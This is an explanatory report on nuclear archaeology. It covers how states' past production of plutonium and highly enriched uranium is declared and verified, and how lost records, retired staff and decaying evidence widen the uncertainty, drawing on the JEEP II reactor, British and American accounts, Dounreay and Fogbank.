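# How the passage of time erodes the verifiability of past nuclear production

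## How a state's past production is declared and checked

Fissile materials can sustain the chain reaction in a nuclear weapon. In practice, they are plutonium and highly enriched uranium (HEU), which is uranium in which the isotope uranium-235 makes up at least 20%. They are the hardest and most expensive part of a weapon to make, so the amount a state has made roughly limits how many weapons it could build. At the beginning of 2025, the world held about 1,240 tonnes of HEU and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium, according to *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) by the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts. IPFM has to estimate most of the military share. Its *Fissile material stocks* explains that only the American and British figures for weapon material rest on official data. The rest are outside estimates, often with large uncertainties.

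Outside estimates may not be good enough if a treaty cuts arsenals to low numbers or a state gives up its weapons altogether. Other governments would then want a figure for a state's total past production and a way to check it. Much of that production is already old. According to the fissile material tables in *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), Britain stopped making HEU in 1962, the Soviet Union stopped making it for weapons in 1988, and the United States stopped in 1992.

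### Making plutonium and highly enriched uranium

Reactors make plutonium from uranium-238, which makes up more than 99% of natural uranium. When a uranium-238 nucleus absorbs a neutron, it turns into neptunium and then, over a few days, into plutonium-239. The neutrons come from splitting uranium-235. Each split releases about 2.4 neutrons, of which one causes the next split, 0.4 are lost and about one makes plutonium. The amount of plutonium is therefore roughly proportional to the energy the reactor produces. *Nuclear Archaeology* (Fetter 1993) gives about one gram per megawatt-day, so a reactor that ran at 100 megawatts of heat for 300 days would make roughly 30 kg. Fuel that stays in the reactor longer builds up more plutonium-240, which weapon designers do not want. Weapon-grade plutonium usually has more than 90% plutonium-239.

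At this stage the plutonium is still locked inside spent fuel, mixed with leftover uranium and intensely radioactive fission products. A reprocessing plant separates it chemically and leaves behind high-level waste. Some plutonium always goes out with the waste, and not always a little. In 1996 the United States put its losses to waste at 3.4 tonnes. Later assessments raised this to 12.7 tonnes, more than a tenth of everything the country had produced, as Göttsche (2024), in *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories for nuclear safety and security*, reports. (Of the 12.7 tonnes, 3.7 were material that officials already knew about but had not classed as waste.)

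HEU is made by enrichment. Natural uranium has only about 0.7% uranium-235, while weapon-grade material usually has 90% or more. An enrichment plant splits incoming uranium (the feed) into an enriched stream (the product) and a depleted one (the tails). Most plants today do this with gas centrifuges; many older ones used gaseous diffusion. Each stage enriches the uranium only slightly, so operators link many stages in series. A plant that can make reactor fuel can, in principle, also make bomb material, which makes an inspector's job harder. By Fetter's figures, 1,000 kg of tails at 0.2% uranium-235 could be left over from making either 220 kg of reactor fuel at 3% or 5.5 kg of HEU at 93%, so an inspector cannot tell from the weight of the tails which one the plant made.

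### Correct is not the same as complete

A state's baseline declaration is its first full statement of what it has made and holds. States that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must submit an initial declaration to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors then check it. The treaty's five recognised nuclear-weapon states do not have to do this for their military stocks.

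A declaration is correct if what it lists is accurate, and complete if it leaves nothing out. Rockwood (2014) explains in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* that inspectors check correctness by verifying that nobody has diverted the declared material to weapons, and completeness by verifying that no undeclared material or activity exists.

For two decades the IAEA worked almost entirely on checking the correctness of states' declarations. Inspectors verified the material on a state's list on the "tacit assumption" that the list was complete, according to an IAEA (2003) article by Richard Hooper, who managed the reform programme that followed. In 1991 a clandestine weapons programme was discovered in Iraq, a state under full inspection. In September of that year the agency's member states asked it to verify both the correctness and the completeness of South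 Africa's inventory, and it has routinely assessed completeness since.

Inspectors can confirm that declared material exists without being able to confirm that the declaration is complete. In 1992, North Korea declared a small quantity of separated plutonium and presented it to inspectors. But the isotopes in its reprocessing waste did not match those in the plutonium, and the IAEA concluded that North Korea had separated more, in kilogram quantities. North Korea cooperated less as the problems surfaced, and by 2003 the agency still could not conclude whether the declaration was complete. South Africa opened its files, and after a long and difficult process the agency found no evidence that its declaration was incomplete.

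Nobody can prove outright that a state's declaration is complete, because that would mean proving that nothing was left out. Rockwood quotes Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, conceding that no safeguards system can give absolute assurance that undeclared activities do not exist. Inspectors can instead look for contradictions and press the state to explain them.

### The material balance

The basic tool for finding contradictions is a piece of bookkeeping:

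expected stock = production − removals

discrepancy = expected stock − measured stock

Production covers everything the reactors and enrichment plants made, plus anything the state acquired from abroad. Removals cover material that went into test explosions, waste, reactor fuel or exports, or that decayed. Inspectors do the same calculation for a single plant over a fixed period. The IAEA calls the result "material unaccounted for" (MUF) and writes it as MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE, where PB is the measured stock at the start, X the additions, Y the withdrawals and PE the measured stock at the end.

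Material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero at a plant that handles countable items such as sealed fuel assemblies. It is almost never zero at a plant that handles powders, liquids or gases, because every measurement has some error and some material sticks in the pipes. Under the IAEA's standards, the expected uncertainty is 0.2% for an enrichment plant, 1% for a plutonium reprocessing plant and 25% for a separate waste store. These values assume normal operation with proper instruments, which the producers of the 1940s and 1950s did not have.

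The American accounts illustrate the effect on a national total. In 2009 the plutonium that the United States could measure came to 2.4 tonnes less than its records implied, against a declared inventory of 95.4 tonnes. For HEU the gap is about 3 tonnes. The United States found these gaps while auditing itself, with full access and no reason to deceive its own accountants. It is unclear whether any of the missing plutonium ever existed. Officials blame old measurements, reactor calculations, recording mistakes and rounding, and an official review traced 68% of the plutonium difference it found to the period before the late 1960s.

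Weighing the material a state presents today cannot show whether its declaration is complete. Suppose a state made 500 kg of HEU, hid 100 kg in a tunnel and declared 400 kg. Inspectors would weigh 400 kg, which matches the declaration, and more accurate scales would not change that. They could detect the hidden 100 kg only by establishing, independently of the declaration, that the state had produced 500 kg. The state could also declare all 500 kg and falsely claim that 100 kg went into waste or test explosions, so removals need checking as much as production does.

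The alternative to reconstructing past production is to search for undeclared warheads. Göttsche thinks this would take extensive short-notice inspections at sensitive military sites, which is "very hard to imagine", and points out that no reliable method exists for detecting such warheads. Reconstruction is less intrusive because it does not require access to the weapons or even to the material.

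### Nuclear archaeology

This reconstruction is called nuclear archaeology. Research on it began around 1990, and Fetter's 1993 article set out the case for it. Fetter first explains why operating records, the obvious source, are not enough. A consistent false history is hard to invent, but people who know a plant intimately could do it, and computer files are easier to alter without trace than old paper. A state hiding plutonium could write a log showing that it never refuelled the reactor. A state hiding HEU could claim that it instead made an amount of reactor fuel that would have required the same uranium and enrichment work.

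Fetter proposed two techniques for checking the paperwork against physical evidence. One would estimate a reactor's plutonium production from the radioactivity that neutrons leave in its permanent parts, and Fetter expected it to be accurate to within about 10%. The other would use the isotopes in enrichment tails. Both were still proposals, and Fetter called for a full-scale trial of the first.

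*The Future of Nuclear Archaeology*, a later paper from the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, widened the purpose of nuclear archaeology from disarmament to security in general. It argues that nobody can be sure all fissile material is adequately protected without a clear idea of how much of it exists.

Göttsche's 2024 article asks how to use the different kinds of evidence together. Pooling that article with Fetter's and Hooper's, the evidence comes to:

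- operating and accounting records, along with those for mining, fuel-making and electricity use;
- the people who ran the plants;
- the permanent structures of shut-down reactors;
- reprocessing waste;
- enrichment plants and their tails;
- the fissile material itself, where inspectors can reach it.

The "integrated approach" combines these using Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities with new evidence. The analyst starts from the state's declaration, allowing that it may be wrong. A reactor simulation then computes the traces each possible production history would have left, and the histories whose traces best match the measurements become more probable. In a simulated case with one declared production run and one hidden run, including information about the declared run cut the uncertainty about the hidden one by roughly 30–50%. This result is only a proof of principle,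 because it assumed the state had told the truth about the declared run and used calculated measurements rather than real ones.

The better argument for combining sources may be that it makes forgery harder, because a forger would have to make the logbook, the waste tank and the reactor core all agree. Göttsche, writing mostly in 2020–21, expected the methods to need at least another decade of development and testing.

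### What a percentage is worth in weapons

Whether an uncertainty of 10 or 20% is good enough depends on how much material it applies to, even if it sounds respectable for reconstructing events from decades ago.

Göttsche uses North Korea as an example, with very rough stocks of 35 kg of plutonium and 750 kg of HEU. A 10% error on the plutonium is 3.5 kg, and a 20% error on the HEU is 150 kg. At 5 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of HEU per warhead, figures from the nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker, the plutonium error equals 0.7 warheads and the HEU error equals 6, or about seven in all.

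The estimate of seven warheads depends on how much material each is assumed to need. Göttsche also mentions that a moderately sophisticated device could need only 3–4 kg of plutonium or 12–15 kg of HEU, in which case the same errors would equal 11 to 14 warheads. No one outside North Korea knows its HEU stock to within 20% today. The tables in Kristensen and Korda give a range of 330 to 1,860 kg, enough for 13 to 74 warheads at 25 kg each.

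For the larger programmes, the same conversion applied to those tables gives the following.

| State | HEU in or available for weapons (tonnes) | Plutonium in or available for weapons (tonnes) | Combined error, in weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 672 ± 120 | 88 ± 8 | about 6,400 |
| France | 25 ± 6 | 6 ± 1 | about 440 |
| China | 14 ± 3 | 2.9 ± 0.6 | about 240 |
| Pakistan | 5.5 ± 1.6 | 0.62 ± 0.21 | about 106 |

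The last column is a crude estimate. It adds the two errors as if both were in the same direction, and it assumes that every state's weapons use as much material as Hecker's North Korean warhead. Russia's errors are about 18% for HEU and 9% for plutonium, slightly smaller than those Göttsche assumed for North Korea. Even so, they are equivalent to more weapons than the roughly 4,400 warheads that Kristensen and Korda estimate are in Russia's military stockpile. Inspectors with full access to Russian sites and files would presumably do much better, but even if they reduced both errors to 1%, about 445 weapons' worth of material would remain in doubt.

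Uncertainty about past production perhaps matters little while arsenals run to thousands of warheads, but it becomes a serious obstacle if they shrink. Göttsche gives the example of a state with 300 weapons and enough fissile material to build 1,000 more, plus or minus 300, which makes the uncertainty as large as the arsenal.

### The material outlasts the evidence

If a state hid enough plutonium-239 or uranium-235 for a bomb in 1970, it would still have enough today, because both decay very slowly. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so about 0.14% of it decays in the fifty years after a plant separates it, and less than 3% in a thousand years. Uranium-235 has a half-life of 704 million years and shows no noticeable decay over these periods.

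Evidence of how much nuclear material a state made lasts decades at most. Someone who was 25 when Britain stopped making HEU would be 89 in 2026. Many records from the early years of the British programme have been destroyed. Owners dismantle reactors and enrichment plants and send waste for permanent disposal. The central difficulty in verifying past production is that each lost source widens the range of production histories that fit the remaining evidence, while any material hidden within that range stays usable.

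Radioactive decay accounts for little of this loss. Calcium-41, one of the traces Fetter suggested measuring in reactor graphite, has a half-life of 103,000 years, more than four times that of plutonium-239. If the graphite is kept, the calcium-41 will still be there long after anyone needs to measure it.

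## Operating records and the staff who can interpret them

Inspectors would probably ask for a state's operating records first, but these are also the easiest evidence to lose. Unlike irradiated graphite, a logbook survives only if someone keeps storing it, and the people responsible for storage have rarely had disarmament in mind. States do sometimes hand over such records, as North Korea did in 2008 when it supplied 18,000 pages to support its plutonium declaration. The public has learned little about what came of them. The fullest public account of how to work from operating records concerns a small civilian reactor in Norway whose owners had no reason to conceal its history.

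### From a power log to a quantity of plutonium

An analyst needs only a few kinds of record. *Document-Based Nuclear Archaeology* (Reistad, Glaser and colleagues, 2022) lists the reactor's power level, the arrangement of fuel in the core, every loading, movement and discharge of fuel, and shipments of fuel to and from the site.

The calculation begins with energy. The analyst reads off how long the reactor ran, and at what power, and adds it up:

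energy = full power × time × capacity factor

The capacity factor is the energy the reactor released as a share of what it would have released by running continuously at full power. Fetter's rule of thumb is that each megawatt-day of energy corresponds to about a gram of plutonium, so if the energy recorded in the power history is 10% too low, the plutonium estimate will also be about 10% too low.

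That gives a total for the whole core. To calculate the amount and isotopic composition of the plutonium in each fuel assembly, the analyst runs a computer simulation using the state of the core after one refuelling and the energy released before the next. The composition depends on burnup, the energy released per kilogram of uranium. In the hypothetical heavy-water reactor that Göttsche uses in *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories for nuclear safety and security*, the plutonium is weapon-grade in fuel removed at 0.8 megawatt-days per kilogram but no longer weapon-grade by 1.8.

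A log that hides a refuelling, as Fetter described, would pass any check on the power history. Suppose a state ran two batches of fuel to 0.9 megawatt-days per kilogram each, then wrote the records to show one batch run to 1.8. The total energy is the same in both versions, so the power log can be accurate. But omitting the refuelling makes two loads of roughly weapon-grade plutonium look like one load of less useful plutonium. Shipment records are therefore important. Two batches need twice as much uranium as one, so receipts for fresh fuel would expose the omission.

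### One week at the JEEP II reactor

JEEP II was a two-megawatt research reactor at Kjeller in Norway, which ran from December 1966 to December 2018. Scientists used its neutrons for experiments, for making isotopes and for treating silicon. Reistad and colleagues chose it partly because its core and fuel design stayed the same for 52 years. The core held nineteen fuel assemblies, and each normally stayed in for 10 to 15 years. All the spent fuel is still on the site, where inspectors could in principle measure it.

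The team went through the archive in July 2021. No Norwegian regulation specifies how long a reactor's operating records must be kept, but most of JEEP II's had survived. Operators had kept handwritten logbooks throughout the reactor's life, recording every startup and shutdown, and the main readings at least once an hour. Up to eleven strip-chart recorders also drew sensor readings on rolls of moving paper. Each used about 1.7 metres of paper a week, so all eleven would have used roughly a kilometre in a year of continuous operation, but long shutdowns reduced the typical yearly total to about 700 metres.

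Very little of that paper is left. At 700 metres a year, the recorders would have filled about 30 kilometres between 1966 and 2011, when digital machines replaced the last of them. About 75 rolls remain. Reistad and colleagues date them to 2008–2013 and do not explain why that range extends past 2011. A label on the shelves reads, in Norwegian, "discard after 5 years". The staff apparently considered the charts the least useful part of the archive, because operators had used them mainly to follow the reactor during a shift and the logbooks tracked the same quantities. The team also noticed that the ink on the surviving rolls can fade significantly.

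Discarding the charts and keeping the logbooks was sensible housekeeping, but arguably the wrong choice for an inspector. The charts were the only continuous record made by a machine, and so the best independent check on what people wrote in the logbooks.

To see what the records could yield, the team picked a week at random from early 2010, when some instruments still wrote on paper and others had gone digital. They wanted to know when the reactor was running and at what power. Two kinds of sensor could answer that:

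- Ionisation chambers around the reactor tank produced an electric current that rose and fell with the radiation, and therefore with the reactor's power. At full power, two of them gave 16.5 and 11.5 microamps. A digital recorder stored the readings every 20 seconds, or 30,240 times a week for each channel.
- Thermometers measured the heavy water on its way into the core and on its way out. At full power and normal flow, the water left 6.15 °C warmer than it entered. These readings were on paper.

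On Saturday 6 February the two records agreed. The reactor ran at its full two megawatts, with six shutdowns of a kind that typically lasted between 40 minutes and three hours. Its capacity factor was 67.1% for the day and 66.9% for the week from 31 January. The weekly figure is equivalent to 4.68 days at full power, or 9.36 megawatt-days.

By Fetter's rule, this would mean about nine grams of plutonium. The true figure was probably lower, because the rule describes reactors that burn natural uranium and JEEP II used enriched fuel. At nine grams a week, it would take more than ten years to accumulate 5 kg, so JEEP II is not a concern, but the same method applies to a reactor fifty or a hundred times as powerful.

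The exercise also shows how badly an analyst could go wrong by guessing a reactor's downtime. In *Preserving the Record*, Glaser (2021) took a first look at one week of the digital data and found the reactor down only 12.2% of the time, compared with a third of the time in the 2010 week. An analyst with no logs for a 100-megawatt production reactor would estimate about 32 kg of plutonium a year by treating the first week as typical, and about 24 kg by using the second. The difference is more than a bomb's worth of plutonium for every year of operation, and it comes entirely from not knowing how much of the time the reactor was down.

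One week is a small sample from 52 years. The team also did not reconstruct the movement of fuel, which is harder and is where someone cheating would focus. The work suggests that the method works when the records exist, the reactor is easy to understand, and the owner is helpful.

The team also ran the week's ionisation-chamber file, about 4.9 megabytes, through the standard algorithm SHA-512 and published the resulting "hash", a string of 128 characters that works as a fingerprint. Changing a single digit in the file produces a completely different string. Anyone who receives the file in 2050 can compute the hash again and check that nobody has altered it since July 2021. The hash can't be used to detect changes made in the eleven years before that, when an operator could have edited the file because of a grudge or on someone's instructions.

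### How records disappear or stop being useful

The JEEP II charts were discarded when their scheduled disposal date arrived, as most records are. Records can be lost this way without anyone trying to hide something. According to Glaser, nobody systematically tries to preserve the records of nuclear facilities to the standard that nuclear archaeology would need.

Digital records are also hard to preserve, but for different reasons. Paper can last for decades if left alone, though people often throw it away because it is bulky. Digital files take up little room, but staff must keep copying them to new media, checking them for corruption and maintaining software that can open them. The JEEP II recorders wrote to compact flash cards, a format that is becoming obsolete, and staff made the backups by hand. During decommissioning, the crews who dismantle a reactor may also scrap the instruments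 that produced the data, leaving analysts unable to test how those instruments behaved.

Records can also survive and still be of little use. Some of the figures that British officials found in their old HEU records had no units of mass, as Göttsche notes, and clerks had rounded others. A "40" in a ledger could be grams, kilograms or pounds. Rounding a single entry matters little, but if a clerk consistently rounds down, the errors add up over thousands of shipments.

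A surviving record may also be out of the public's reach. Britain's Ministry of Defence has withdrawn files on the weapons programme from the National Archives while it reviews them, according to its *Review of nuclear archive records*. The news site Declassified UK reports that the review covers 100,000 files, about 67,000 of which were public again by 2021. Independent historians, who have done much of the outside estimating so far, cannot negotiate access to withdrawn files, though inspectors working under a treaty presumably could.

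### What Britain could reconstruct

The official British and American histories of military fissile material are the best evidence of what records remain when a government searches its own files in good faith.

Britain started with the records at Aldermaston, the site that makes its warheads. The UK government's *Plutonium and Aldermaston*, published in 2000, totals the plutonium that entered and left the site. According to these records, Aldermaston had acquired 16.83 tonnes by March 1999 and disposed of 13.61 tonnes, which should have left 3.22 tonnes. The auditors found 3.51 tonnes, an unexplained surplus of 0.29 tonnes.

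The report attributes this mainly to poor early records. Staff had destroyed the original documents for early transfers from Sellafield, the site that separated the plutonium, although Sellafield's annual accounts still gave the amounts. Records from other sites were incomplete or missing. The surviving paperwork does not show where another 0.37 tonnes came from.

The government calls the 0.29-tonne discrepancy "a reasonable outcome" because it is only 1.7% of all the plutonium that Aldermaston acquired. That percentage makes the records look a little better than they are. Confidence in them is very high for the 1980s and 1990s, but the years before the mid-1960s are a problem. By the report's annual figures, Sellafield had delivered about 2.7 tonnes by the spring of 1965, out of a total of 14.7 tonnes. If the whole discrepancy arose in those early years, it equals about 11% of Sellafield's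 deliveries in that period. The individual errors could well be larger than 0.29 tonnes, because this is a net figure in which missing deliveries and missing removals partly cancel out.

Finding more plutonium than the records show is better than finding less for an owner worried about theft, but it is at least as bad for an inspector, who would use the records to work out how much the state ought to have. If the records are 0.29 tonnes too low, the state could hide that much, enough for 58 warheads at 5 kg each, and the rest of its stock would still match them. There is no reason to think Britain hid any plutonium, and it disclosed the surplus when it could have kept quiet, but an inspector cannot count on other states to do the same.

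The British account has another gap, which matters more for past production than the missing delivery notes do. It begins with deliveries to Aldermaston and does not calculate how much plutonium the reactors made, because nobody had ever needed to compile the discharge records. Officials saw some of these records during the review but could not tell, without an exhaustive search, whether all of them still existed. Even a full set would not have been enough, because Sellafield reprocessed military and civil fuel in the same plant, and its records of what went in and came out lack the necessary detail.

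The HEU account had a similar result. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Global Fissile Material Report 2010* (2010) gives the figures from Britain's six-page declaration of 2006. Acquisitions of 26.36 tonnes and removals of 4.72 tonnes should have left 21.64 tonnes, but the audited stock was 21.86 tonnes. The surplus of 0.22 tonnes would be enough for about nine warheads at 25 kg each. The declaration attributes the difference to missing records, inaccurate early measurements and "the difficulties of interpreting remaining records".

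In *The United Kingdom's Defence Nuclear Weapons Programme*, a summary published with the plutonium review, the UK Ministry of Defence doubts that any state with a past weapons programme will ever be able to account for all its material with absolute accuracy. The ministry still thought the work worth doing, as a sign of good faith and a check that declared stocks are consistent with past production. It may have been excusing its own poor record-keeping, but Britain had no obvious motive to exaggerate the problem. Britain also had a small programme and a cooperative bureaucracy, so larger programmes are unlikely to find the job easier.

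### What the United States could reconstruct

American records improve sharply around 1970. Electronic accounting began in the late 1960s, and measuring instruments got better at about the same time. *The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944–2009* (U.S. Department of Energy, 2012) says that uncertainty about how much plutonium the country produced, processed and discarded is greatest from the mid-1940s to 1970.

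According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Highly Enriched Uranium* (2001), tracking HEU typically involved hundreds of thousands of transactions a year, but many of the records from before 1969 survive only as summaries. Some of these give only total enriched uranium, without separating HEU from the low-enriched uranium used in power reactors. Even if those totals are accurate, they cannot be used alone to work out the amount of HEU, the figure an inspector would most need.

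The Y-12 plant in Tennessee caused particular trouble because workers there blended HEU with less enriched uranium, which changed the total weight of HEU on the books. The department could not find the figures for blending before 1976. When it added up total uranium, its records indicated a stock of 731.1 tonnes of HEU, but the actual stock was 740.7 tonnes, 9.6 tonnes more.

The match was closer for uranium-235 alone, with calculated and actual stocks both at 620.3 tonnes. This is less impressive than it looks, because the department counted 3.2 tonnes of "inventory differences" (material that earlier stocktakes had failed to find) as a removal, and subtracting missing material tends to make the books balance.

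In the same report, the department raised its figure for total American HEU production from the 994 tonnes it had announced in 1994 to 1,045.4 tonnes. The increase is only about 5%, but it is more than twice Britain's entire declared military stock. The department also corrected the cumulative inventory difference for K-25, an enrichment site in Tennessee, from minus 43 kg of uranium-235 to plus 113 kg. Someone had originally presented the figure for 1987 alone as the total for all years.

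A record can survive and be readable but still contain wrong numbers, which better archiving would not correct. Between 1954 and 1970, Rocky Flats, the Colorado plant that made plutonium parts for warheads, recorded 333 kg of plutonium in its waste. A later study raised this to 1,101 kg because the instruments of the 1950s and 1960s could not measure plutonium accurately inside a waste drum. Although the total rose, the figure for 1968 fell from 68 kg to 26 kg.

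Reistad and colleagues, however, warn against assuming that nuclear-weapon states kept worse records than others, and mention that the operating records of many, perhaps all, American plutonium production reactors have reportedly survived. They give no source for this, so it deserves some caution, but it fits with the department's statement that it drew on original paper records going back to the early 1940s. If so, the United States may be able to reconstruct what its reactors made better than what happened to the plutonium afterwards, because reactor logs do not depend on measuring the contents of waste drums. Nothing comparable is public for Russia or China.

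### Testing whether a record is genuine

A state with something to hide could also hand over a complete, well-organised archive that it had recently fabricated. Forensic document examiners have several ways to test for this, most of them developed for wills and cheques. They would need to determine when the entries in a reactor log were written, whereas courts usually need to know who wrote a document.

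The age of paper is hard to determine over a few decades. Examiners can check whether a site used the same paper stock throughout, but a careful forger would look for old unused stock. Ink is usually more helpful. Examiners can identify its dyes, pigments and solvents, which manufacturers changed over the years. An ink first sold in 1985, for example, could not have been used in a logbook in 1972. Examiners can also measure how far the ink has degraded. Degradation depends heavily on heat, light and damp, so this works best for comparing pages that have been stored together. It is better at showing that one page differs from those around it than at giving a date.

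Examiners can also light a page at different wavelengths, from infrared to ultraviolet, to reveal alterations or a second ink. Writing in a logbook leaves faint indentations in the pages underneath, which specialised equipment can detect up to seven sheets down. These indentations show the order in which someone wrote the pages, making it harder for a forger to replace one week in the middle.

Reistad and colleagues report that the technique works on documents up to 60 years old, which in 2026 means documents from 1966 or later. Britain stopped making HEU in 1962, and the worst British and American records are older still. If that limit is right, inspectors are losing the best test for a tampered logbook for the years in which they would most want to use it.

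The other main approach is to compare records of different physical quantities, as the team did with the ionisation chambers and the thermometers. The sensors worked independently, and at JEEP II one set of readings was on paper and the other in a digital file. A forger would have to fake both sets so that every shutdown appeared at the same time in each.

It is debatable how hard it would be to forge matching records. The temperature and current readings both follow from the reactor's power, so anyone who knows the ratios can invent a power history and calculate matching readings from it. It would take more work to reproduce the way the water cools after a shutdown, the random jitter in a real signal, and the quirks of an old pen recorder. A state with its own reactor engineers and a few years to prepare might manage it. It could not easily fake decades of operation without making a mistake,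 but inspectors would still have to find the mistake. They can also compare the records only for periods where both sets survive, which at JEEP II means a few years out of 52.

The paper makes only modest claims for the forensic examination of records. According to the paper, if reasonable doubts about a set of records persist, inspectors would be expected to set the documents aside and go back to physical samples. The paper also raises the question of why a state would forge its records when it could simply say that they were lost. That question may be more damaging than any weakness in the forensics.

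A state's claim that its old operating records were lost or destroyed is plausible, because Britain destroyed early records and Norway labelled its charts for disposal. Inspectors cannot treat a missing archive as evidence of guilt when honest states have missing archives too. About all they can do is check whether the gaps are suspicious, as they would be if a state had kept its routine invoices from 1974 but lost the refuelling log.

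### What operators know that the logbook leaves out

A staff member with long experience of running JEEP II found the records in the Norwegian archive for the visiting researchers and explained what they meant. Reistad and colleagues say in a footnote that without this person they would have struggled to see the significance of certain entries or to draw conclusions from them. They needed this help even though they were specialists and the reactor was simple, with a log format that had barely changed in half a century.

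People write logbooks for colleagues who already know most of the background. An operator has no reason to write down that a certain gauge always reads high, or that "special run" means the isotope order that comes in every second Tuesday, because the next shift knows this.

Old operating records can cause public disputes once the staff who could interpret them have left, as happened in Britain in 1998. In June of that year, a working group at Dounreay, a nuclear research site in northern Scotland, reported on an old waste shaft. Its figures implied that the site had lost 170 kg of uranium-235 between April 1965 and September 1968, enough for about seven warheads at 25 kg each. The site's operator insisted that the uranium had never existed. According to The Herald, some people suspected that it had gone to the weapons programme at Aldermaston, and the affair led to an accusation that the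 prime minister, Tony Blair, had misled Parliament.

The government's safeguards office investigated and agreed that nothing had gone missing. A minister told Parliament that the working group had misread 30-year-old records because it did not understand the accounting terms of the time (Hansard, 1999). By modern methods, the unaccounted material would have been "significantly less than 86 kg", or under 1% of what the site had processed. Accountancy specialists could have reviewed and explained the old reports before anyone published the alarming figure.

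Nobody had lost the Dounreay records. The handwriting was presumably legible and the numbers may have been perfectly correct. What had gone was the meaning of the words at the top of the columns, and it had taken only thirty years, within the same organisation and the same country. (The result did suit the government, and a sceptic might have liked an outside body to repeat the exercise. The explanation is plausible all the same, because similar confusion turns up elsewhere.)

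The central term in nuclear accounting has changed meaning. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Plutonium Removals* explains that before 1978 American accountants used the term "material unaccounted for", which at various times included routine operating losses, accidental losses and samples taken for quality control. Today's "inventory difference" leaves those losses out. The same phrase can therefore mean different things in American ledgers from different years. In Britain the concept did not exist until April 1970. When an MP asked in 1981 for the amounts unaccounted for since 1960, the minister replied that no comparable earlier figures were available (Hansard, 1981). An analyst who builds a fifty-year series from these numbers without talking to someone who filled in the forms is likely to repeat Dounreay's mistake.

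### Tacit knowledge

Sociologists call knowledge that people have but do not write down "tacit". Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made the best-known argument about it in this field in a 1995 *American Journal of Sociology* article on the "uninvention" of nuclear weapons. After interviewing weapon designers, they argued that designing a bomb depends on judgement that people acquire by working with those who already have it. Their historical evidence was that copying had proved hard. The Soviet Union had detailed information from spies about the first American plutonium bomb, and Britain had scientists who had helped to build it, yet both needed years to produce their own. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought that if a whole generation of designers retired without successors, nuclear weapons would in a limited sense have been uninvented. Somebody could invent them again, but would have to redo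 much of the work.

The United States accidentally lost much of the knowledge needed to make one of its own warhead materials. Fogbank is the code name of a classified material used in some American warheads. The Y-12 plant made it until 1989, but could not make it when the government needed more in the 2000s to refurbish the W76 warhead. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that officials had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. The refurbishment ran late and over budget.

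According to an account from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, the problem arose because the original process had depended on an impurity in one of the ingredients, and the new plant used a purer version of that ingredient. The workers of the 1980s could not have passed this on, because they had not known that the impurity mattered.

Fogbank is an imperfect parallel for inspection, because making something is much harder than reading about how somebody else made it. An inspector only needs to understand a 1960s reactor's logbook, not run the reactor, and one knowledgeable person and a few days may be enough for that, as they were at JEEP II. Dounreay is the closer parallel, and the knowledge missing there was the sort that would fit in a two-page glossary. But Fogbank does show that interviews cannot recover everything, because the staff never knew some of the facts that shaped a plant's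 output.

### Interviews, retirement and memory

Inspectors have used interviews to fill gaps in records and test official accounts, most visibly in Iraq. Before the 2003 war, the UN Security Council demanded private access to Iraqi scientists, and IAEA inspectors questioned people who had worked in the former nuclear programme, sometimes at their desks during surprise visits and sometimes by appointment. In March 2003 the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the council that interviewees had at first insisted on taping the conversations and keeping the tapes, and that some had agreed to talk without a recording only under pressure. They were probably afraid of being punished if they contradicted the government's declaration.

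Interviews are also useful when nobody is under suspicion. For a study of how Britain obtained and used uranium, published by the Danish Institute for International Studies (DIIS, 2014), researchers interviewed current and retired officials to fill gaps in the documents.

In either case, somebody has to be alive to answer. The American records are weakest for the years up to 1970, and anyone who was already a senior accountant or shift supervisor by then, and so understood how the whole plant fitted together, would now be well past 90. Records and knowledgeable staff are therefore scarce for the same years, and neither can make up for the other. In 1999 a commission set up by the US Congress and chaired by a retired admiral, Henry Chiles, warned that the country's nuclear weapons workforce was ageing and needed to pass on its skills while it could. But the commission was concerned with keeping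 warheads reliable. That work does not require knowing how the accounts of a now-closed reactor were kept in 1962, so nobody trains a successor to remember it.

Staff who are still alive may not remember correctly. In a 1990 Dutch study, Willem Wagenaar and Jop Groeneweg compared statements that witnesses had made about a wartime prison camp in the 1940s with statements from the 1980s, when a former guard faced prosecution. Witnesses generally remembered the camp well, but some had forgotten the names of guards who had mistreated them, and some had forgotten murders they had earlier described seeing. If people can forget such events, a retired operator cannot be expected to recall how many fuel assemblies came out of a reactor in March 1963.

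Former operators are most useful for explaining documents. Asking them how much they made is nearly useless after fifty years, and a confident answer may be worse than none. It is much better to show them a page and ask what an abbreviation means, because they once used it every day and investigators can check the answer against other pages.

Exit interviews and oral histories can partly stand in for living staff by preserving what the columns in the records meant, which units the plant used, which instruments nobody trusted, and how operators recorded an unusual run. Such interviews would cost little, and they would probably have prevented the scandal at Dounreay. Interviewing staff when they retire also captures their memories while they are still fresh, and usually before treaty negotiations give anyone a reason to coach them.

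A recorded interview covers only the questions the interviewer thought to ask. The Norwegian researchers learned what to ask by working in the archive and getting stuck. Someone conducting exit interviews at a reactor today has to guess where an analyst will get stuck in 2060, and will sometimes guess wrong. The best remedy is probably to carry out the reconstruction now, as a rehearsal, with the retiring operator in the room, and to write down every point where the analyst needs help. This takes weeks of skilled work for each plant and has to happen while the logbooks and the operator are both still available.

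## Production reactors and reprocessing waste after shutdown

When a state has lost its records, or inspectors doubt them, inspectors can examine the reactor itself. Years of operation change some of the atoms in its permanent parts. These changes last, and they are very hard to fake because only neutrons can cause them. A shut-down core is probably the most durable evidence of how much plutonium a state has made, provided nobody takes it apart. Reprocessing waste often outlasts the reactor, but it is much less reliable evidence of quantity.

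### How neutrons mark a reactor core

Operators replace a reactor's fuel many times, but the graphite or steel around the fuel usually stays in place for the reactor's whole life. Neutrons from the fuel pass through this material, and the total number that cross each square centimetre over the years is called the fluence. A reactor that makes more plutonium also releases more neutrons, so an inspector who can measure the fluence can estimate how much plutonium the reactor made.

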